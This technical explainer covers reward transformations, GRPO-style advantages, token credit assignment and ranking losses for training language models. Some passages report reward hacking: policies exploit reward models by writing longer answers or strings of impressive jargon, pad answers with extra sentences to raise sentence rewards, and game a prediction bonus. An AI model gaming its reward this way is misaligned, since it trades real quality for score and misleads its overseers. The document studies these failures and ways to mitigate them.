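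The simplest transformation is centring, which subtracts a baseline, such as the average score or the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, to make updates less noisy. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation. Min–max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A sigmoid, or logistic function σ, flattens high and low scores gradually.

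Suppose the scores so far have an average of 1, a standard deviation of 2, a minimum of −5 and a maximum of 7, and a reference answer scores 1:

| Raw score | Centred | Standardised | Clipped to one standard deviation | Min–max | Sigmoid of centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
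| 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Centring, standardising and min–max scaling preserve the relative spacing of the scores, so raising a score from 5 to 7 increases the reward as much as raising it from 1 to 3. With the sigmoid, going from 1 to 3 adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 5 to 7 adds less than 0.02, so a policy gains little by raising an already high score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call the sigmoid version Preference as Reward (PAR):

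$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the transformed reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's answer y to the reference answer y_ref. The initial model, before reinforcement learning, writes the reference answer. The policy's first answers are therefore about as good as the reference answers, and their centred scores lie near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. Fu and colleagues averaged the probability over ten reference answers per prompt, but using one worked about as well. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference answer, worked much worse.

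Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, using a win rate adjusted for answer length. It also scored the trained model from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
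| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When trained on raw scores, the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Its answers more than doubled in length and sometimes degenerated into strings of impressive technical words. The log-sigmoid, which other researchers designed to combine several rewards, flattens only high scores.

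It is surprising that clipping failed, because a fixed ceiling on the reward helped in a separate test. One likely reason is that the clipping range followed the running average, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. Min–max scaling did well even though it doesn't flatten high scores. It shrinks all the rewards, which makes a given KL penalty stronger relative to them. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty also reduced the damage. Comparing the transformations with the penalty tuned separately for each would show how much the sigmoid's shape contributes.

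The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% also exaggerates the sigmoid's benefit, because it compares the policies after a full pass through the data, when the run with raw scores had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. When training continued for a second pass, PAR's win rate held up while min–max scaling's declined.

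### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

Flattening the rewards weakens the training signal, because a policy learns from differences in reward. If its likely answers all receive nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's expected reward:

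$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Variance depends on how far apart the rewards of two random answers are, as the second form shows, while accuracy depends only on which reward is higher. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks answers A, B, C and D with scores of 3.02, 3.01, 3.00 and −5, and the policy almost never writes D. The policy then has almost nothing to learn from, because the differences among its likely answers are tiny. Rescaling all the scores together doesn't fix this, because the gap between C and D takes up nearly all of the range.

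Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one, for example one that gives a single excellent answer a high reward but gets most other comparisons wrong. Because variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to give, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

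To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on pairs it had labeled. The pairs came from the starting policy, UltraFeedback or a mixture of the two. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
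|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the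 gain, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only a few reward models. Among the five learned ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so the case against accuracy rests mainly on the compressed reward, which was built to make this point. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not improve as much.

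### Scoring each answer against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage takes the place of Ψ in the policy-gradient update. For the four answers rated 5, 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67.

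GRPO's rescaling removes the arbitrary zero point and scale of a reward model's scores. Adding 10 to every score in the group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO also doesn't need the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. However, the advantages don't reflect the group's overall quality, so the best of four terrible answers can be reinforced as strongly as the best of four excellent ones.

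Dividing by the standard deviation also treats tiny differences like large ones. If the ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 4.1, the last answer's advantage is +1.73, the same as with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5. This helps if the judge is precise and the last answer really is slightly better. If the extra 0.1 is noise, the policy gets a large update in a random direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum error in the GRPO update is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

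GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose four answers have centred scores of 4, 4, 4 and 6. The sigmoid turns these into three rewards of 0.982 and one of 0.998, but after the division the last answer's advantage is +1.73, the same as without the sigmoid. This may be one reason PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to very large rewards making PPO's critic unstable, since GRPO has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B and GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81% for PAR.

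### Dr. GRPO's two corrections

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's objective should include neither the division by the standard deviation nor a second division in the loss. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both.

The second division is by the length of the answer. GRPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized by −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Because each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less, the policy learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

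Removing the division by the standard deviation corrects a bias toward very easy and very hard questions. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, their standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this effect as a change of objective. In large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p for each question instead of p. A small increase in the success rate then counts about five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%. The extra weight may be welcome on hard questions, but it is difficult to justify on questions that the policy already answers correctly almost every time.

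Liu and colleagues used GRPO and Dr. GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer at first with both methods. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its reasoning performance was about the same. Shorter wrong answers are the expected effect of the length correction, and the researchers made both corrections together, so the results give little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation correction.

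### Does dividing by the standard deviation matter?

Developers can also divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts instead of within a single group. *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes two versions of this approach, one of which also takes the baseline from the batch. The table shows the advantages for a batch of two groups, one rated 5, 4, 4 and 1 and the other 4, 4, 4 and 4.1.

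| Baseline | Divide by | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | Group's standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.00, +0.33, +0.33, −1.67 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Group average | Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | +1.50, +0.50, +0.50, −2.50 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03, +0.08 |
| Group average | Batch's standard deviation | +1.41, +0.47, +0.47, −2.36 | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, +0.07 |
| Batch average | Batch's standard deviation | +1.13, +0.22, +0.22, −2.53 | +0.22, +0.22, +0.22, +0.31 |

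Subtracting the group average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the small difference small and still removes the reward model's overall scale. Subtracting the batch average instead gives all four answers in the second group positive advantages, so the signal depends partly on how easy the prompt is.

In mathematics training, the choice of which standard deviation to divide by, if any, has made little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from Mistral, also found similar performance. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO was no larger than the difference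 between two runs of the same method.

These results may not hold for judges' ratings, because right-or-wrong rewards limit the distortion that dividing by the standard deviation can cause. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in a group of up to 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at least 0.24 unless all the rewards are equal. Since it can't exceed 0.5, the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about two at most. Graded scores have no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when the reward is the share of 40 people who chose an item, the division can amplify one person's vote 40-fold. Training diverged in one of its experiments, but a different model trained normally with an added control on length.

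Wang (2026) reports a clearer failure in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language-model agents to complete household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turned it into a full-strength signal. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable, and their success rate fell to 1% or less. Reducing the bonus tenfold didn't help, because the division cancelled the change. Removing only the division raised the success rate to about that of agents trained without a bonus. The bonus came from a fixed rule, but the division could also amplify small, noisy differences in a judge's scores when all the answers are about equally bad.

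The division can also distort the behavior a reward was designed to encourage. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average when the model reports its true probabilities. With the division, the model's forecasts became too extreme, although it picked the right outcome about as often as without the division.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) rescale rewards from a rubric and a judge by subtracting the group average and multiplying by 6, which keeps the advantages about as large as GRPO's. They left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation to avoid unstable rescaling when a group's rewards are close together. On their scale from 0 to 1, rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 give the last answer an advantage of 0.09. If that answer scores 1.00 instead,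 its advantage is 0.90.

Scaling by a constant is a sensible default for graded scores, but it keeps any imbalance between rewards that measure different things. In *GDPO* (2026), a model learned to use software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. With GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but none did when GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed. The method that worked best normalised each reward separately before adding them.

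## How is one verdict on a whole answer spread over its tokens?

A reward is one number for a whole answer, but an update changes the probability of every token in it. Written out over tokens, the policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is token number t, y_{<t} is the text before it and T is the length of the answer. Every token gets the same Ψ. If a judge marks down a 300-token answer because of one wrong date, training also makes the rest of the answer less likely. Working out how much of the verdict each token deserves is called credit assignment.

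GRPO copies the answer's advantage to all its tokens. This is right on average, because harmless tokens appear in good and bad answers alike, so their positive and negative advantages cancel out over many samples. In a small group they may not cancel. Suppose two answers begin with "Hello" and two with "Hi", and one of the "Hello" answers gets the date wrong. If that answer gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1, subtracting the average gives an advantage of −0.75 for the wrong answer and +0.25 for each of the others. The advantages for "Hello" then add up to −0.5 and those for "Hi" to +0.5, although the greeting made no difference to the rewards. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), such sparse rewards still work well for language models because rewards based on human feedback are typically informative and accurate.

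### A final reward and a running forecast

PPO gives each token a small reward of its own through the KL penalty and adds the judge's verdict at the last token. In the notation used here, the version that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, describe as standard is

$$r_t \;=\; -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

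PPO spreads the reward R over the earlier tokens using its critic, or value function, which predicts the reward still to come after each token. A token's advantage then depends on how that prediction changes.

In a three-sentence answer, the forecast might be 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after the first sentence and 0.2 after the second, which contains a wrong date. If the final reward is 0.1 and the KL penalty is left out, the changes are +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so the second sentence is penalized most. PPO can also subtract each forecast from the final reward, which gives −0.5, −0.6 and −0.1 and penalizes the good first sentence too. A setting called λ blends the two methods. Using the changes assigns credit more precisely, but only if the forecasts are accurate.

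The value function struggles to learn accurate forecasts because it usually sees only one final reward per answer. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) let the value function read other sampled answers and their rewards before making a forecast. Its forecasts became more accurate as it read more answers, and the policy improved faster.

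### Sums, averages and longer answers

Direct losses have no value function. DPO adds up the log ratios of an answer's tokens, while SimPO and length-normalised DPO use averages per token. Suppose training makes every token in a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer 5% more likely than under the reference policy:

| | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log ratios | 0.49 | 4.88 |
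| Average log ratio | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Weight of each token in the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each token in the average | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the implicit reward is summed over tokens, the reward of an answer ten times as long as another rises ten times as much, even when its tokens changed no more than the short answer's. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives this as its reason for averaging. The sum doesn't always favour long answers, because if every token became 5% less likely, the long answer's reward would fall ten times as much. Averaging removes this effect of length but gives each token in the short answer ten times the weight of a token in the long one.

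Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice, which many developers make without noticing, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training. If a batch contains these two answers and the loss is averaged over all 110 tokens, the long answer supplies 91% of the weight. Averaging within each answer first gives each answer half the weight, but it creates the length bias that Dr. GRPO corrects.

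Policies do get longer in practice, but the arithmetic may not be the main reason. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. These are the average lengths of the trained models' answers, in tokens:

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
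|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias term | 341 | 344 |

SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), adds up log ratios over the same number of tokens from each answer. For the two answers above, it would use all 10 tokens of the short one and a random 10 from the long one. Yet policies trained with it produced answers at least as long as DPO's. This suggests most of the growth came from the annotators' preference for long answers, although the comparison doesn't include averaging.

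BA-DPO adds a learned number to the margin when one answer is much longer, so that this number, rather than the policy, can fit the preference for length. It removed about half of the growth in length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes can't be used to tell a bias shared by all annotators from a real advantage of longer answers, so it is unclear whether half is the right amount.

### Reading DPO token by token

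The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss with each token as an action. Let V*(s) be the best achievable total from the text so far, s, counting both future reward and the KL penalty. For the best policy π*, each token satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;=\; r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

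where r(s_t, y_t) is the token's own reward, without the KL penalty. The right-hand side is the change in forecast that PPO's value function tries to estimate. When these changes are added up over an answer, the intermediate forecasts cancel. What remains is the total reward minus V* for the prompt, which cancels in a comparison just as β log Z(x) did.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes "1912" (right) or "1921" (wrong) with equal probability and then continues with the same text. The finished answer gets a reward of 2 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. With β = 1, the best policy writes "1912" 88% of the time. The log ratios are +0.57 for "1912", −1.43 for "1921" and 0 for every later token, so all the credit goes to the date even though the reward came at the end.

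This result describes the best policy, and DPO may not reach it. A single DPO update still gives every token in an answer the same weight, so the policy has to learn which tokens matter from many comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues offer evidence that it can. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. In a DPO-trained model, the implicit rewards of the altered words stood out, while those of the other words barely changed. The researchers call this a qualitative result that needs a larger study, and errors this obvious are an easy test.

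Later results are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows an example in which DPO gave tokens nearly equal rewards, although it scored several wrong ones lower. According to *Se-DPO* (2026), the set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changes considerably during training.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact words in an answer. Raising one answer's reward may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. A token's high log ratio may therefore reflect favoured wording instead of a good point. Ordinary reward models usually ranked paraphrased and translated answers more accurately, though implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Some developers use token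 log ratios anyway. *ARCA* (2026), for example, describes a method that passes DPO's log ratios to PPO as rewards for individual tokens.

### Dividing one score without new labels

A reward model can also help locate the tokens responsible for its score. *SCAR* (2025) splits an answer into spans, scores partial texts made from them and averages how much each span adds over every order in which the spans could be added. These averages are called Shapley values. Suppose the first sentence alone scores 1, the second alone scores 0, both together score 3 and an empty answer scores 0. The first sentence adds 1 if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 2. The second sentence gets the remaining 1. Training with these shares converged faster and reached higher rewards than training with a single final reward. But the method relies on scores for fragments, and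 reward models are normally trained on complete answers.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, avoid scoring fragments. They use the reward model's gradient to estimate d, how much the reward would change if a token became more likely, and reweight the answer's advantage A:

$$\tilde{A}_t \;=\; A \cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d/\tau)$$

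The softmax turns its inputs into positive shares that add up to one, and the temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. For three tokens with d values of 1, 0 and −1, the advantages are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27 when A = 1 and τ = 1. When A = −1, they are −0.27, −0.73 and −2.00, so the token that seems to hurt the reward most gets the largest penalty. In both cases, the average advantage is still A, and every token's advantage has the same sign as A.

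The researchers trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraFeedback prompts, each from two starting points. The new method had higher average scores than GRPO on all four measures in all four settings. The methods differed only in how they divided credit among tokens, so this is good evidence that giving every token equal credit wastes some of the signal in a preference reward. The new method requires a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy, and it can't correct a reward model that rewards the wrong things.

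When an answer has several rewards, equal credit also gives each token credit for criteria that have nothing to do with it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares equal credit with assigning each reward to the relevant tokens, both using GDPO's separately normalised rewards. On prompts with 5 to 13 constraint rewards, the targeted method scored 2.4 and 3.2 points higher on a test with unfamiliar constraints.

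### Judging sentences and steps

A developer can ask judges for verdicts on parts of an answer instead of inferring which parts deserve the credit. Wu and colleagues first tested this on toxic text, using one automatic toxicity scorer to train two policies. One policy received a single reward at the end, and the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Because the scorer was the same, the larger drop came from placing rewards closer to the text that caused them.

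People marked three kinds of errors in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false sentences, and missing information in the answer as a whole. A separate reward model was trained for each kind. People preferred answers from the policy trained with these reward models 30.5% of the time and answers from a policy trained on ordinary preferences 24.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. For each question, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing all six pairs among four answers.

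With sentence rewards, a model can game the score in a new way, by writing more sentences. If each true sentence gets +1, each false one gets −1 and 80% are true, an extra sentence adds 0.6 on average, even if it isn't useful. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, with much of the text copied from the source passages. The toxicity rewards avoid this problem because each is a change in the same score, so their total doesn't depend on the number of sentences.

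Step-level labels became popular in mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model complete a solution eight times from each step. If three of the eight attempts reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 3/8, and its hard label is 1 because at least one attempt succeeded. A reward model trained on the hard labels supplied a reward after each step. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with PPO on these rewards scored 84.1% on grade-school problems, compared with 81.8% when the reward came only at the end.

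These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a strong model can recover from a mistake and a weak one can fail after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of labels. The error score in the table combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model must find the first wrong step, with accuracy on correct ones.

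| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Error score | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, but they were no better for picking solutions with the right final answer. None of the three did better than taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time. Penalising every flawed step can therefore improve the reasoning without improving the answers, and some steps don't affect the answer.

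Sampling also takes a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that uses binary search to find only the first wrong step, which would test at most four of the ten steps. An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to check, so a judge would have to evaluate every continuation.

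### Dense rewards for open-ended answers

Written feedback offers another way to get a signal for each token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the model feedback on its answer, such as an error message or a judge's evaluation, and use the resulting predictions to train the same model without the feedback. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives the reward for each possible token as

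$$r_t \;=\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where z is the feedback. If the comment "the date is wrong" lowers the probability of "1921" from 50% to 5%, that token's reward is −2.3. A word whose probability doesn't change gets 0. The method needs no reward model, but the model has to understand the feedback well enough to connect it with the right words.

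It can also miss the consequences of early choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that existing versions compare the two predictions one token at a time and ignore how a token affects the text that follows. In a two-step example, this training never moves from its starting point, where the expected reward is 1/3, although a better policy exists.

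*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) evaluates individual claims in long factual answers with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. One set of probes finds claims that are probably false. The policy then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each of these claims, and other probes score its retractions and corrections. The probes were trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, and rewarding a response with them costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini. During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can't raise its reward just by changing its own internal vectors.

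The full system reduced false claims by 58% on Gemma 3 12B, mostly by using the probes while the model was answering. Inserting corrections into the text made later claims more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The remaining 10 came from the trained policy making fewer false claims on its own.

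## How do comparisons within a group of answers become rewards?

When a policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge can compare them instead of scoring each one alone. The developer can then compute a training loss from the resulting ranking, or turn each answer's wins and defeats into a reward for reinforcement learning.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the judge takes the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of each pick is proportional to exp(s), where s is the answer's score. For the order A, B, C, D this gives

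$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) \;=\; \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

If all four answers have equal scores, the probability of the ranking is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, the same as for any other order. If the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best-ranked to worst, the probability rises to 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.31. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.16. With only two answers, the product has one factor, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

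The scores can come from a reward model or be a policy's implicit rewards. With implicit rewards, β log Z(x) cancels as it does for pairs, so DPO extends directly to rankings. Rafailov and colleagues proposed this version but did not test it, as *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out.

A developer could also split the ranking into its six pairs and add up their DPO losses. Both methods use the same order but push the scores differently. These are the pushes when all four scores are equal:

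| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

Training on the pairs pushes A up as hard as it pushes D down. Plackett–Luce pushes D down harder than it pushes A up, because D is passed over in all three picks, while A is a candidate only in the first.

### Weighting pairs by their place in the list

Neither loss uses anything except the order. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in one and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in the other, which both losses treat identically. Their own method, LiPO-λ, borrows a loss from research on search engines. It keeps the DPO loss for every pair but gives each pair a weight:

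$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \big|G_i - G_j\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right| \cdot \log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1, \quad D_i = \log_2(1+\tau_i)$$

Here ψ is an answer's label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its current position in the list when ranked by the policy's scores. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart, and the second is large when one of the answers is near the top of the list. Their product is how much discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality, would change if the two answers swapped places. The base of the logarithm in D only rescales all the weights.

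Suppose A, B, C and D have labels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the policy already ranks them correctly. The weights are 0.57 for A–D, 0.37 for A–C, 0.15 for A–B, 0.12 for B–D, 0.04 for B–C and 0.02 for C–D. The three pairs that include A make up 86% of the total weight. This emphasis on the top answer makes sense for a search engine, whose users look mostly at the first result. It is more debatable for a language model, since C–D gets the smallest weight even though the judge rated C a 4 and D a 1.

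Liu and colleagues tested the loss with a 770-million-parameter policy that wrote eight answers per prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair of answers, and each answer's label was its average chance of winning. LiPO-λ beat both versions of DPO, as well as SLiC, on summarization and dialogue. Every version of DPO they tried also improved when it learned from lists of more than two answers. The extra answers therefore helped even a pairwise loss, though Liu and colleagues consider the Plackett–Luce loss an ineffective way to use them.

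### Rankings against pairs in 2026

Plackett–Luce did better in a newer experiment, at least with a larger model. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, trained two Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. They used DPO on chosen–rejected pairs and the Plackett–Luce loss on complete rankings. They also corrupted some of the training rankings. To measure how well each trained model ordered new answers, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

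| Training rankings | 0.6B, DPO | 0.6B, Plackett–Luce | 8B, DPO | 8B, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Worse answer moved to the top in 40% of rankings | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| Worse answer moved to the top in every ranking | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

On clean data, complete rankings raised the share of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter model ordered correctly from about 66% to 68%, but did not help the smaller model. When every ranking had the wrong answer on top, complete rankings helped both models, presumably because the rest of the ranking was still informative.

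The advantage of lists over pairs disappeared when the policy wrote fresh answers during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 25.0% of the time when the model was trained on pairs and 23.8% when it was trained on lists of four. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the finer distinctions that longer lists require. To compensate, they mix in a small share of the loss for the least likely ranking, which is the reverse of the order given by the current scores. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a 5% share raises the loss from 1.16 to 1.46. Like label smoothing, this stops the gaps between scores from growing without limit. With this change, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers 27.7% of the time for pairs and 28.9% for lists.

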